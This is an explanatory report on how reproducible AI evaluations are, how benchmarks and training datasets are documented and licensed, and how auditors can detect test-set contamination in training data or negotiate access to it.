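Singapore and Korea then agreed on scenarios and grading criteria, but each built its own software to run them, an approach not used in the larger exercises. The agents handled routine office and customer service work, such as onboarding new employees or processing refunds. The institutes checked whether the agents did the work correctly and whether they leaked private data.

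The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) reports the first round, in which the Singaporean and Korean institutes each ran three models ten times on each of 11 scenarios, for a total of 660 runs. The best model was fully correct and fully safe in 39.4% of Singapore's runs and 8.2% of Korea's. With that many runs, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about ten points. The institutes attribute the difference to the set-up and the scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools step by step. Both institutes still ranked the three models in the same order.

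For the second round, the institutes refined the test and changed the set of models. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026), published in June, reports the results. Each institute contributed six scenarios and ran all twelve.

| | Singapore | Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Same for both | Three agent models, scenarios, criteria, grader | Same |
| Software | Its own | Built on Inspect |
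| Tools | Simulated or local copies | Live services or local copies |
| Simulated user | Talks with the agent directly | Answers when the agent calls an "ask user" tool |
| Limit per run | 60 steps | 150 messages |

The next table gives the share of runs that met every criterion for both correctness and safety.

| Scenarios | Agent | Singapore's runs | Korea's runs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's six | A | 16.7% | 15.0% | 1.7 points |
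| Singapore's six | B | 58.3% | 35.0% | 23.3 |
| Singapore's six | C | 23.3% | 26.7% | 3.3 |
| Korea's six | A | 21.4% | 20.0% | 1.4 |
| Korea's six | B | 36.4% | 31.7% | 4.7 |
| Korea's six | C | 19.2% | 18.3% | 0.9 |

Baek and colleagues concluded that scores are hard to reproduce with independently built software, even on the same scenarios. Results on this measure look more reproducible than that conclusion suggests. Each rate comes from at most 60 runs, so chance could easily account for five of the six gaps, and the institutes again agreed on the order of the models. It isn't clear why the gaps shrank, since both the test and the models had changed after January.

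The exception is Model B on Singapore's scenarios, where the results differed mainly in correctness. Model B was fully safe in 100% of Singapore's runs and 98.3% of Korea's, so an audit that checked only for leaks would have found close agreement. But it was fully correct in 58.3% of Singapore's runs and 35.0% of Korea's.

Some of the combined rates are close even though the underlying results differ more. Model C's combined rates differ by less than a point, but on Korea's scenarios it was fully correct in 65.4% of Singapore's runs and 50.0% of Korea's. The gaps also depend on how unfinished runs are counted. Singapore left out 17 runs of Korea's scenarios that hit the step limit. Counting them as failures would lower Model B's rate from 36.4% to 33.3% and narrow its gap from 4.7 points to 1.7.

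Readers can make this correction because the tables include the counts behind the percentages. They can also use the counts to spot an error in one entry, which gives 242 out of 284 as 80.0% instead of 85.2%.

The two institutes' tests were less independent than their separate software suggests, because both used the same model to grade runs and to simulate the user. In the January round, people who checked a tenth of the runs had disagreed with the grader on 18% of safety verdicts at each institute. If the grader is too lenient, both institutes' scores rise, so comparing them would not reveal the error.

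### A design that would give a reproducibility figure

None of these exercises yields a usable reproducibility deviation. A rough estimate from the Singapore–Korea results, taken as the square root of half the mean of the six squared gaps, is 7 points. This would mean that two institutes could differ by about 19 points without either being wrong. But Model B's large gap accounts for over 90% of the variance. Without it, the deviation falls to 2 points and the acceptable difference between institutes to 5.5. Two institutes are too few to show whether gaps like Model B's are rare or common.

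A study that could settle this would combine the pilot's frozen open model with the Singapore–Korea approach of separate software and repeated runs:

1. An organiser fixes a few open models, the test items and a written protocol, and publishes a content hash for each file.
2. At least eight institutes build their own software from the protocol and run the whole test five times.
3. Each institute files its scores and logs before it sees anyone else's, and the first results count.
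4. The organiser calculates the within-laboratory and between-laboratory variances separately for each test, because scores near 96% have less room to vary than scores near 50%.
5. Everyone then grades the same saved answers, for which a panel of people has already settled the right verdicts.

The last step separates disagreements about grading from differences in how the institutes ran the model. It also supplies an accepted value, as a proficiency scheme does, so it can reveal an error that every institute shares.

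Singapore and Korea each completed 360 runs in the second round. Eight institutes working at that scale would need 2,880 runs in total, which looks manageable for a network of ten members. It may be harder to find eight teams willing to publish their uncorrected first scores.

The organiser would also have to decide how much software the institutes may share. Since the pilot, the Network has moved towards common prompts and a common harness, which makes joint tests faster and probably reduces disagreement. But if all eight institutes used Inspect with the same scripts, the resulting deviation would apply only to auditors who use that same setup. A regulator who expects a company's own expert to challenge a finding needs to know the deviation among auditors who share only the written protocol.

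## Surveys of how datasets and evaluations are documented

Several institutes can build the same test independently only if someone has described it in detail. Surveys since 2024 have found that benchmark authors and AI developers usually leave out facts a second team would need. Most of these surveys record whether authors disclosed something, which is much easier to establish than whether the disclosure is true.

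### What the main forms record

Researchers proposed datasheets for datasets in 2018 and model cards in 2019. In a datasheet, the makers of a dataset explain where the data came from, how they collected and labelled it, and which uses it suits. A model card describes a trained model, including its intended uses and usually some test results. Both are in ordinary prose, which a program can't easily check or compare.

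Croissant is a machine-readable format for describing datasets. *Croissant* (Akhtar, Benjelloun and colleagues, 2024) uses PASS, a large collection of images, as an example. A datasheet includes a question about the data's licence, and Croissant records the licence in a single field.

| Form | How it records the licence for PASS |
|---|---|
| Datasheet question (paraphrased) | Under what licence do you distribute the dataset? |
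| A possible answer in prose | Anyone may use and adapt the dataset if they credit its makers (CC BY 4.0). |
| Croissant field | `"license": "cc-by-4.0"` |

Croissant also has a field for each file's content hash and can mark which records belong to the training, tuning and test sets. An auditor's software could use these to confirm that it has the right file and records before a test starts.

By 2024, the repositories Hugging Face, Kaggle and OpenML offered more than 400,000 datasets in this format. They mostly built the descriptions from information they already held, so the number doesn't show how complete the descriptions are. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (Longjohn, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of over 1,800 text datasets in which 69% had an "unspecified" licence on Hugging Face. A program can read that value, but an auditor still doesn't know whether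 she may use the data.

Neither a datasheet nor a Croissant file describes how someone ran a test, and a model card often gives a score without the settings. Evaluation Cards, which Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, introduced in June 2026, try to fill this gap. Evaluators don't have to complete a new form, because software collects what already exists in benchmark descriptions, test records and model catalogues. Each card shows:

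- whether the basic settings for a rerun are available
- how much of the benchmark's documentation exists
- whether the developer or someone else reported the score
- whether scores from different set-ups or organisations differ by more than 5%

The cards also state what a score refers to. In one example, GPT-5's reported score of 0.994 on MATH is its accuracy on one part of MATH-500, within a collection of benchmarks run by the tester Artificial Analysis. A reader who knew only the name "MATH" might compare that score with one for a different set of problems.

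### What benchmark authors disclose

An early survey, *BetterBench* by Reuel, Hardy and colleagues (2024), scored 24 benchmarks on 46 criteria covering design, implementation, documentation and maintenance. At least two reviewers examined each benchmark and agreed on 0, 5, 10 or 15 points for each criterion. Quality varied widely. Most of the benchmarks didn't report statistical significance, and most didn't make their results easy to replicate.

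The survey counted an average of 10 points as reasonably good, but a benchmark can score above that and still have a serious gap. One of the eleven implementation criteria is reporting any measure of uncertainty. A benchmark that failed this criterion and met the other ten would average 13.6 points.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is the largest review of published benchmarks, covering 445. A keyword search of six leading conferences up to 2024 found 2,189 articles. A language model narrowed these to 522, and 29 experts chose the final 445 and answered a fixed set of questions about each.

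| Practice | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined the property they set out to measure | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Reused at least some data from existing benchmarks | 42.6% |
| Chose at least some items at random | 17.1% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

The usual margin of error assumes that test items were chosen at random, but fewer than one in five benchmarks included any randomly chosen items. Reusing items from another benchmark can also carry over errors in its answer key.

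Two reviewers independently coded 46 of the papers, and their average agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.524, where 1 is perfect. For a yes-or-no question, that means they gave the same answer about 76% of the time. Differences of a few points between the percentages therefore mean little, but it is unlikely that most benchmarks reported uncertainty and the coding missed it.

Authors also say little about the people who label their data. Longjohn and colleagues cite a survey of more than 100 papers introducing computer vision datasets, 36.6% of which did not describe the annotators. An auditor of the invented hiring classifier would have the same problem if she had the recruiters' verdicts but didn't know who the recruiters were.

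### Twelve benchmark papers and one rater

*What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) began with two reports whose scores on SWE-bench Verified were about ten points apart for what seemed to be the same model. After an afternoon of reading, Moghadasi and Ghaderi still couldn't tell which score to cite. The reports used different scaffolds, and the maintainers of the official scaffold had since changed its version label.

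They then scored the original papers for eight agent benchmarks and four static ones, such as multiple-choice exams, in which the model only answers questions. One person read each paper and the benchmark's public code repository, and scored each of five fields 0 (absent), 0.5 (partial) or 1 (disclosed).

| Field | Eight agent papers | Four static papers |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark version, subset and grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
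| Scaffold, tools, limits and test environment | 0.44 | Not applicable |
| Model settings | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Counts of each type of failure | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Mean of all applicable fields | 0.38 | 0.66 |

None of the agent papers identified the test environment by a content hash. Several used a version label instead, which the maintainers can later attach to different software. None of the papers reported the cost of running the models, although one method can use a thousand times as many tokens as another to reach the same score.

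The gap between the agent average of 0.38 and the static average of 0.66 is only approximate. Removing the scaffold field, which doesn't apply to static benchmarks, would lower the agent average slightly, to 0.36, although Moghadasi and Ghaderi write that the field pulls that average down. The rater also seems to have applied some rules unevenly. MBPP, a static benchmark, got full marks for cost because its authors reported the computing used for training, but SWE-bench got zero even though its authors reported training time. If MBPP had also received zero, the static average would be 0.59.

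AgentBench got full marks for model settings and SWE-bench got half marks, although both papers state how the model picked its words and that it had one attempt per task. Moghadasi and Ghaderi acknowledge that a second rater could move two or three scores, and they call the study a pilot. They also had to score two of the agent papers from only the abstract and the code repository's introduction. The agent papers would probably still score lower than the others, but twelve hand-picked papers can't give an average for the field. The scores also apply only to the papers that introduced the benchmarks, and later reports of results may contain more detail.

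### What developers disclose

When developers report scores on public tests, readers need to know whether the test items were also in the training data. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, checked the flagship models of 30 developers, using results published before September 2024. A model passed if its training data were public, or if the developer had published meaningful overlap figures and explained how it measured the overlap. Zhang and colleagues didn't judge whether the method was sound.

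Nine of the 30 models passed. Four had public training data, and the developers of the other five (OpenAI, Meta, Alibaba, Writer and Apple) had published an analysis or described how they filtered the data. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro failed because Google had given too few details of its method. Most of the other models that failed had no analysis.

A stricter survey, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, ranging from data sources to how the company handles misuse, and found that none adequately disclosed overlap between training and test data. OpenAI, Meta, Alibaba and Writer had all passed the 2024 survey. But the two surveys cover different models and may apply different standards, so the change doesn't prove that these companies became more secretive.

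The index's average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, when IBM scored 95 and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. This drop also needs careful interpretation, because the researchers replaced many of the indicators and, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), made several stricter. They also added companies and gathered the information for six of them, whereas in 2024 every company submitted its own report. Part of the decline is real, since some companies stopped disclosing information they had published before. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

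Evaluation Cards provide the widest view of how developers and others report test results. Reuel, Chim and colleagues applied them to more than 100,000 results on 635 benchmarks. They grouped the results by model, benchmark and metric, and 96.5% of the groups lacked at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test, such as the degree of randomness or the maximum answer length. In 180 cases, both the developer and an outsider reported results for the same model and benchmark. The outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' entries contained none.

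These figures describe what the software found in its sources, so a setting that a developer gave only in a report's appendix could count as missing. The problem is clearest for whole benchmarks, where the median benchmark had 10.7% of the expected documentation (3 of 28 fields). The software had a detailed description for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks, so many fields would have stayed empty whatever the authors had published.

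Only 1.8% of model-benchmark pairs had results from more than one party, so an auditor can't check most published scores against anyone else's. In 94 of 181 groups of scores that came from several organisations, the scores differed by more than 5%. The threshold doesn't account for chance, so some of these differences may be harmless.

Developers' own reports remain hard to compare. In early September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta released models within about a week. In *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) tried to compare them and found that the companies often ran different tests. Even when two companies reported the same benchmark, they might have used different versions, tools or settings.

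### Versions, corrections and withdrawals

An auditor usually gets a public dataset from a repository, where the dataset's makers or the repository's staff can post corrections and warnings. Longjohn and colleagues, who are repository curators, describe several cases in which users learned of problems with a dataset too late.

Researchers have tested classifiers for decades on Iris, a small table of flower measurements. Several versions circulated, and the 90th flower has a petal length of 4 in one version and 5 in another. Published accuracy figures for Iris are therefore not always comparable. A repository can prevent this problem by enforcing version numbers and change lists.

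A dataset on liver disorders has a last column that shows which records belong to the training set and which to the test set. Its makers didn't explain the column clearly, and many highly cited papers treated it as the diagnosis to predict, so their models learned to predict which set a record belonged to.

A dataset of German bank customers, which researchers use to test credit scoring, shows how hard it is to get a correction to users. The documentation had the wrong codes for eight variables. In the housing column, for example, 2 stands for tenants, but the documentation listed it as homeowners. An auditor who relied on it to compare the two groups would have reported tenants' results as homeowners'. The statistician Ulrike Grömping traced the original publications, worked out the right codes and donated a corrected dataset in 2019. But the corrected version has a new name, and the 1994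 original is still widely used.

Creators sometimes withdraw a dataset. The creators of Tiny Images, a set of 80 million pictures, did so because it contained offensive content, and the website Papers with Code put a warning on the dataset's page. But in a study of six well-known withdrawals, the creators of three datasets gave no reason, and researchers often keep using withdrawn datasets. Longjohn and colleagues want repositories to keep a permanent page for each withdrawn dataset, with the reasons for its withdrawal and instructions for people who already have a copy.

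Repositories differ in how much responsibility they accept for the data they host. Zenodo and Mendeley, for example, store and share files without reviewing them. An auditor who downloads a test set from such a site has a stable copy, but nobody there has checked that the labels or the code table are right.

### What a completed form can prove

Defenders of documentation say it makes checking possible. Grömping could correct the bank data only because earlier authors had written down where the data came from. But the faulty codes also came from the documentation, and for 25 years they looked as authoritative as correct ones.

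A developer's statement can be wrong even when it is specific and published. GPT-4 is one of the nine models that passed the overlap survey, because OpenAI had published an analysis, but Zhang and colleagues also use it as a warning. OpenAI had reported strong results on programming problems from the website Codeforces and said that there was no contamination. Someone outside OpenAI then found that GPT-4 solved all ten of the pre-2021 problems tested and none of the more recent ones, which suggests that it had memorised the old answers.

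Even a complete and accurate form may describe a poor test. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) cites an earlier finding that τ-bench, the customer service benchmark, counted empty responses as successes. MBPP has the highest disclosure score of the twelve benchmarks in the May 2026 audit, at 0.88, but its short Python exercises are of a kind common online, so contamination is a particular risk.

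Moghadasi and Ghaderi found no false statements in the twelve papers, but this is only mildly reassuring. They compared the papers with a checklist and did not rerun any tests, so an invented number of test items would not have lowered a paper's marks.

They concede most of the broader objection. They call disclosure "a necessary but not sufficient condition for trustworthiness" and say that a paper with a perfect score could still report a bad experiment. But they argue that if the omissions they found occur mostly because nobody asked authors for the missing details, the remedy is software that records those details automatically at the end of each run. They released patches of about 30 lines that do this for two agent scaffolds.

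Automatic records would prevent many omissions and honest mistakes. They suit facts the software can observe, such as the model's name, the time limit or the file's hash. They are much less useful for facts about people's decisions, such as why the makers excluded some applicants or how they instructed the annotators. A correctly formatted record can also contain errors. For example, Moghadasi and Ghaderi's checking program accepts a randomness setting of 999, far above any sensible value.

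A second reply is that outsiders can refute a specific statement but can do little when a developer publishes nothing. OpenAI's statement about Codeforces was wrong, but the outsider could test it. Zhang and colleagues likewise expect auditors to check developers' published overlap figures with completion tests, canary strings and new questions. On this view, a developer can avoid the risk of having a false figure refuted by publishing nothing, so auditors should treat missing information at least as seriously as information they doubt.

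Documentation matters most where outsiders can't repeat the test. In November 2026, OpenAI published a model card with evaluation details for a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse. Possessing such images is a crime in most countries, so very few people could legally assemble a test set. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) welcomed the card in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* because platforms had relied on a handful of classifiers with almost no public evidence of how well they worked. Margaret Mitchell, one of the paper's co-authors, led the original proposal for model cards. Platforms can now use OpenAI's figures to decide how to deploy the classifier, but they have to take those figures largely on trust.

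### Compliance records used as test results

Regulators and companies also collect records of what happens after a system goes into use. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, warn against using these records to rank systems. Their example is California, which required self-driving car companies to report how many miles they tested on public roads and how often the automated system disengaged. The state did not intend the reports for comparing companies, which could choose their own routes and vehicles.

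Federal crash reports have a different weakness. They count crashes but not miles driven, so a company with more cars on the road will tend to report more crashes even if each car is safer. Several reports may also describe the same crash. Lin and colleagues identify four mismatches of this sort, and similar ones could easily arise with an AI chatbot. The examples in the last column are invented.

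| Mismatch | Self-driving cars | Complaints about a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| The event is not the ability in question | A disengagement may not mean that the car was unsafe | Users may complain about a correct refusal |
| Nobody counted the opportunities | Crashes without miles driven | Complaints without the number of conversations |
| Conditions differ | City streets or quiet suburbs | Schoolchildren or programmers |
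| Companies record events differently | Some have better access to crash data | Some have a complaint button on every answer |

Adding the missing counts helps, but the company with the best data often has the most to gain from a good result, so Lin and colleagues call for transparent methods and, where possible, independent replication. For example, one study could compare crashes over 7.14 million miles in Waymo's driverless cars with estimates for human drivers because Waymo, which operates the cars, had the mileage data.

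Lin and colleagues also propose an "evaluation contract", which states what is needed before anyone can draw a comparison from operational data. It covers the ability in question, the events that count, the number of opportunities, the conditions of use, how the data arose and what the results are compared with. This resembles pre-registration, except that someone else has already collected the data for another purpose. They support their argument with examples and have not measured how often people misuse compliance data.

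The warning also applies to transparency scores and to the documents developers will have to prepare under laws such as the EU's AI Act. IBM's score of 95 on the transparency index means it disclosed far more about its model, Granite 3.3, than xAI did about Grok 3. A hospital choosing between the two models could not use those scores to tell which one gives fewer wrong doses.

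## Direct inspection of training data

An auditor who has the training data can search it for test items instead of inferring a leak from the model's scores. She can also check where the data came from, whom it describes and how many labels are wrong. Few developers of large models allow this, so most of what we know about such inspections comes from public datasets.

### Lineage and licences

A dataset's lineage is the record of where each part came from and who changed it. An auditor can use it to see where test items could have entered and whether the developer had permission to use the data.

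The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of lawyers and AI researchers, traced the licences of 1,858 text datasets used for fine-tuning (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2023, *The Data Provenance Initiative*). Annotators collected every licence statement from papers and hosting sites. They kept only the licences that the makers had given to the data, not the accompanying code, and classed each dataset by the strictest one.

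The share of datasets with no listed licence was similar on GitHub (72%), Papers with Code (70%) and Hugging Face (69%), and the tracing reduced it to about 31%. The sites' labels were too permissive for 16 to 29% of the datasets, but these figures include datasets that had no listed licence and turned out to have a restrictive one. Hugging Face listed 122 datasets (7%) as open to commercial use when the annotators found non-commercial or academic-only terms. That count depends on the audit's decision to treat OpenAI's terms of use as a non-commercial licence, which is legally disputed.

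Later audits covered more of the chain from original sources to trained models. *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech and Video* (2024) reviewed nearly 4,000 datasets. Only 25% had non-commercial licences, but over 80% of the content in each medium carried restrictions from its original sources that the datasets didn't document. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) followed licences from datasets to the models trained on them and found that non-commercial terms were kept in only 20.7% of cases.

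*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) checked 1,015 datasets labelled with permissive licences, which allow almost any use if the user passes on the licence text and copyright notice. The licence text was missing from 96.5% of the datasets, and only 2.3% had both the text and the notice. These gaps are mostly failures of paperwork and don't show that the makers object to reuse, but they leave users without proof of permission.

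Lineage is harder to trace when a model wrote the data. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of open language models whose training data include 1.1 billion documents written by OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. An auditor can search those documents, but OpenAI hasn't published what GPT-OSS-120B was trained on. If GPT-OSS-120B had memorised a benchmark, the documents could contain the benchmark's content in different words.

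### Duplicates across training and test sets

To find exact duplicates, the auditor standardises spacing and capitals, computes a hash for each record and looks for hashes that occur in both the training and test sets. This misses records that are related but not identical. In the hypothetical hiring classifier's data, one person may have applied twice with slightly different CVs, so the auditor should also check that no applicant appears in both sets.

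Exact copies of test items can get past a developer's own filters. Spiesberger and colleagues found at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a logic-grid benchmark, word for word in data used to train Olmo 3. Olmo's developers had reported results on that benchmark and have since corrected the data.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University list duplicates as one of eight types of leakage in their survey, *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (2023). Other types include using the test set to choose variables, and using information that would not be available at the time of the prediction. They found leakage in 294 papers across 17 scientific fields, and their list later grew to 648 papers in 30 fields. The cases came from published reports of errors, so the survey shows how widely the problem has spread but not what share of papers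 have it.

Kapoor and Narayanan also reanalysed studies that predict civil wars, where complex models had seemed far better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. After they corrected the errors, the complex models did not perform substantively better. One error was filling in missing values using the training and test data together. Checking for duplicates between the training and test sets would not reveal this, so an auditor also needs the code that prepared the data.

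### Searching for overlapping text

Auditors search large text collections for word sequences that also appear in test questions, because a web page that contains a test question usually contains other text too. For example, the invented question "What dose does a child of 20 kg need at 15 mg per kg?" has 14 words and therefore seven overlapping eight-word sequences, from "What dose does a child of 20 kg" to "20 kg need at 15 mg per kg". The auditor looks up each sequence in an index of the training data.

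| Text in the training data | Sequences found |
|---|---|
| The same question, word for word | 7 of 7 |
| "What amount does a child of 20 kg need at 15 mg per kg?" | 5 of 7 |
| "What dose does a child of 20 kilos need at 15 mg per kg?" | 0 of 7 |
| "Each kilo of body weight calls for 15 mg. How much for a 20 kg patient?" | 0 of 7 |

Replacing "kg" with "kilos" leaves the search with no matches because all seven sequences contain "kg". A longer question would still produce some matches after one substitution, but the search can miss a full paraphrase of any length.

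*Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) searched web text for 50-character strings from 24 benchmarks. It labelled a benchmark item "dirty" if at least 80% of the item's strings appeared somewhere in the collection being searched. In DCLM-baseline, a 17-terabyte collection for training language models, 27.7% of the sampled MMLU questions were dirty, compared with 0.2% for GSM8K. Of the dirty items in that collection, 82.6% appeared with the correct answer.

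The highest rate, 40.1% for the reading test SQuAD, is less alarming than it looks because a match may show only that the collection includes a Wikipedia article. Xu and colleagues searched for the passages in reading tests, and SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia.

An institute has the resources to run this search. Xu and colleagues indexed 46 terabytes of text in 50 days on a single machine, and the index took up 44% as much space as the text. Short queries took less than half a second.

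Developers use similar searches to clean their data before training. The procedure in *K2-Horizon* has five steps:

1. Split each test item into a question, an answer and any passage.
2. Build an index of its sequences of eight tokens.
3. When a training document contains one of these sequences, extend the match token by token.
4. Score the overlap, giving rare sequences more weight and requiring a closer match for short items.
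5. Delete every document that scores 0.85 or higher, and log the deletion.

The team scanned for 208 benchmarks but deleted documents only for the 18 on which it reports results. An auditor who chooses one of the others can't assume the training data is free of it. The deletions removed 88,625 documents, and MMLU and its harder version, MMLU-Pro, accounted for 84.6% of the matches.

Stock phrases such as exam instructions can cause false alarms. *MixtureVitae* (2025) reduces them by removing common words and boilerplate before it forms sequences of 13 words. It also ignores any sequence that occurs in the benchmark's own training questions, since developers may legitimately use those questions.

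An auditor can measure the effect of a leak by deleting the matches and retraining the model, if she can afford to. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) did this with a model of 1.34 billion parameters to test whether contamination explained the success of a method for selecting training text. Deleting the 0.13% of records that shared a 13-word sequence with any of 12 benchmarks reduced the method's advantage over random selection from 4.13 to 3.40 points. The paper concludes that this rules out contamination as the explanation, but that conclusion is too strong because paraphrased items would have survived the deletion.

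Spiesberger and colleagues searched for reworded copies of benchmark problems using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. A language model then judged the closest pairs. All the filters they tried, used together, removed only 10.87% of the copies they had found of problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, and 0.57% of those for MBPP. Embedding 260 gigabytes took about two days on eight high-end chips and covered only 1% of the text from Olmo 3's main training stage.

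*SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) describes a compromise between exact and embedding searches. The program matches similar words and allows small insertions or deletions. It usually searches 1.4 trillion tokens in under 0.3 seconds, but its index takes up 21.6 terabytes. It could plausibly match "kilos" with "kg", but because it matches words in order, it would probably miss the reworded question in the last row of the table.

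### Groups and labels

To check representativeness, the auditor compares each group's share of the training and test sets with its share of the people on whom the system will be used. She should also count combinations of groups, because a training set of 20,000 applications might include 800 from people over 55 but only 60 from women over 55.

These counts require group labels, which many datasets lack. *Data-Centric Governance* (McGregor and Hostetler, 2023) describes a fictional company that checks only that its system doesn't use sensitive attributes. The company misses discrimination that occurs because users' locations correlate with those attributes. Data divided by group would have revealed this discrimination.

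For large collections, auditors often have to use language or country instead. *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech and Video* found that organisations in Africa and South America had created less than 0.2% of the content in every medium, and that geographical representation had not improved for a decade. But the location of a dataset's maker only roughly indicates who is represented in the data.

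To estimate the share of wrong labels, the auditor draws records at random and has experts relabel them without seeing the original labels. If the experts find 12 errors in 400 records, the estimated error rate is 3%, with a 95% range of about 1.6% to 5.2%. If they find none in 299, the auditor can state with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. These bounds barely depend on whether the dataset has 20,000 records or two million.

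The bound on a group's error rate depends on how many of its records the auditor samples. If 4% of applicants are over 55, a sample of 400 will include about 16 of them, and finding no errors among those 16 only rules out error rates above 17%. The auditor should therefore sample each important group separately. The bound also assumes that the experts don't share the original recruiters' prejudices.

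### LAION-5B and its replacement

In March 2022, the German non-profit LAION released LAION-5B, a dataset of 5.85 billion links to captioned web images that developers used to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. Thiel (2023) reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that the dataset contained 3,226 suspected links to child sexual abuse material, of which outside parties had confirmed 1,008.

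LAION responded that it had developed and applied its own filters for illegal content before release. It withdrew the dataset in December 2023. On 30 August 2024, LAION (2024) announced a replacement, Re-LAION-5B, in two versions. It had compared the entries with lists of links and image hashes from child protection organisations. The Decoder's *LAION releases AI dataset Re-LAION-5B purged of links to child abuse images* reported that this removed 2,236 links. Such lists cover only known material, so LAION could not promise that nothing else remained.

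The new name lets an auditor tell which version a developer used, but it doesn't change the copies people already had or the models trained on them. If a developer reports "trained on LAION" without a version and date, an auditor can't tell from the report whether the links were included.

A dataset of links also has a versioning problem. A website's owner can replace or delete an image without changing its link, so two auditors with identical lists may download different pictures. A content hash of the list would be the same for both auditors, so the evaluation record also needs a hash of each image.

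### When the auditor cannot see the data

Assessors under the EU's AI Act will have a right to access some training data, but most auditors have to negotiate for access. There are four main arrangements.

| Arrangement | Main cost | Unproven step |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised visit | Staff time and a secure workplace | The files on show are the ones used in training |
| Queries run by the developer | One index, then little per query | The index is complete and the developer reports every match |
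| Sampled extract | Secure transfer and a privacy review | The sample comes from all the data, and rare content is absent |
| Cryptographic proof | Far more computing than ordinary training | The method works for models of current size |

A supervised visit allows every check described so far. In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) call on-site work the preferred format but say it is currently unfeasible as a general requirement. Governments may fear espionage by foreign inspectors, and AI has no equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Voluntary visits are possible in the meantime.

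Queries run by the developer take little effort, but the auditor could reveal a secret test by asking the developer to search for it. She could send hashes of eight-word sequences instead of the text, and the developer could compare them with hashes of its own data. The sequences shouldn't overlap. If they did, a developer that recognised one could guess the next word, check the guess by hashing the resulting sequence, and recover the whole item one word at a time.

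The auditor can partly check the developer's honesty with control queries. If the developer says that it trained on Wikipedia, she can include sentences from Wikipedia, and a report of no matches would show that the search is faulty. Finding matches wouldn't prove that the index covers all the training data. Tlaie and Farrell consider secure hardware that shields data from the computer's operator the most promising way to keep inputs private, though nobody knows whether it can handle models with billions of parameters. Searching text takes less computation than running such a model, so the hardware may suit this purpose sooner.

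A random sample of the training data can reveal a widespread leak but will probably miss a rare one. Suppose the training data contain one copy of each of the auditor's 400 harmful requests, and she receives a random 1% of the data. She will find four copies on average and has about a 98% chance of finding at least one. If only ten requests leaked, that chance falls to about 10%. Similarly, a random sample of one million entries from LAION-5B would have had about an 84% chance of missing all 1,008 confirmed links.

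The auditor should choose the sample herself. The developer can first commit to the whole dataset by giving her a hash of each record, and she then picks records at random. This stops the developer from selecting clean records after the request, but not from omitting a file before computing the hashes.

A zero-knowledge proof could in principle show that a model was trained by a stated procedure on committed data, without revealing the data. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh et al., 2024) reports that proving each training step of an image model with 10 million parameters took about 15 minutes. The largest K2-Horizon model has 375 billion parameters and took 450,000 steps in its main training stage. Even if each of those steps took only 15 minutes to prove, proving them one after another would take about 13 years.

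*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a check that needs less computation. The developer keeps a transcript containing the data, the code and copies of the model saved at different points in training. A verifier reruns selected stretches of training and checks whether the model predicts recently used data unusually well, as models normally do for a short time after training on it. The verifier has to see the data, so this method is better suited to a supervised visit, where it could help link the files to the model. Very small additions to the data, such as a leaked benchmark, are the hardest to detect.

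Neither kind of proof shows that the data are free of test items. Showing this requires a separate search, or a second proof that somebody ran such a search correctly.

If a developer refuses all four arrangements, the auditor can search the web for her test items. *BenchMarker* does this, assuming that a question available online is probably in at least one model's training data. The search can warn her against using a public benchmark, but it doesn't show what a particular developer collected, and it misses data the developer bought or generated.

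### The dispute over access

Developers have a commercial reason to keep their data secret. The K2-Horizon team compared three mixtures of the same sources and predicted that a model with about 31 billion parameters would have an average score between 55.1 and 57.4, depending on the mixture. A competitor that knew the best mixture could skip the experiments. But an auditor looking for leaked test items only needs to know whether the data contains them, and she can learn that without seeing the proportions.

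Privacy is a stronger reason to refuse an extract than to refuse a search. Training data can include personal details, and every copy outside the company adds a way for them to leak. Tlaie and Farrell give the example of an evaluator who carelessly stores login details where outsiders can find them. A search that returns only the number of matches exposes much less, although someone with unlimited queries could still find out whether a named person is in the data. The developer can reduce this risk by restricting the queries.

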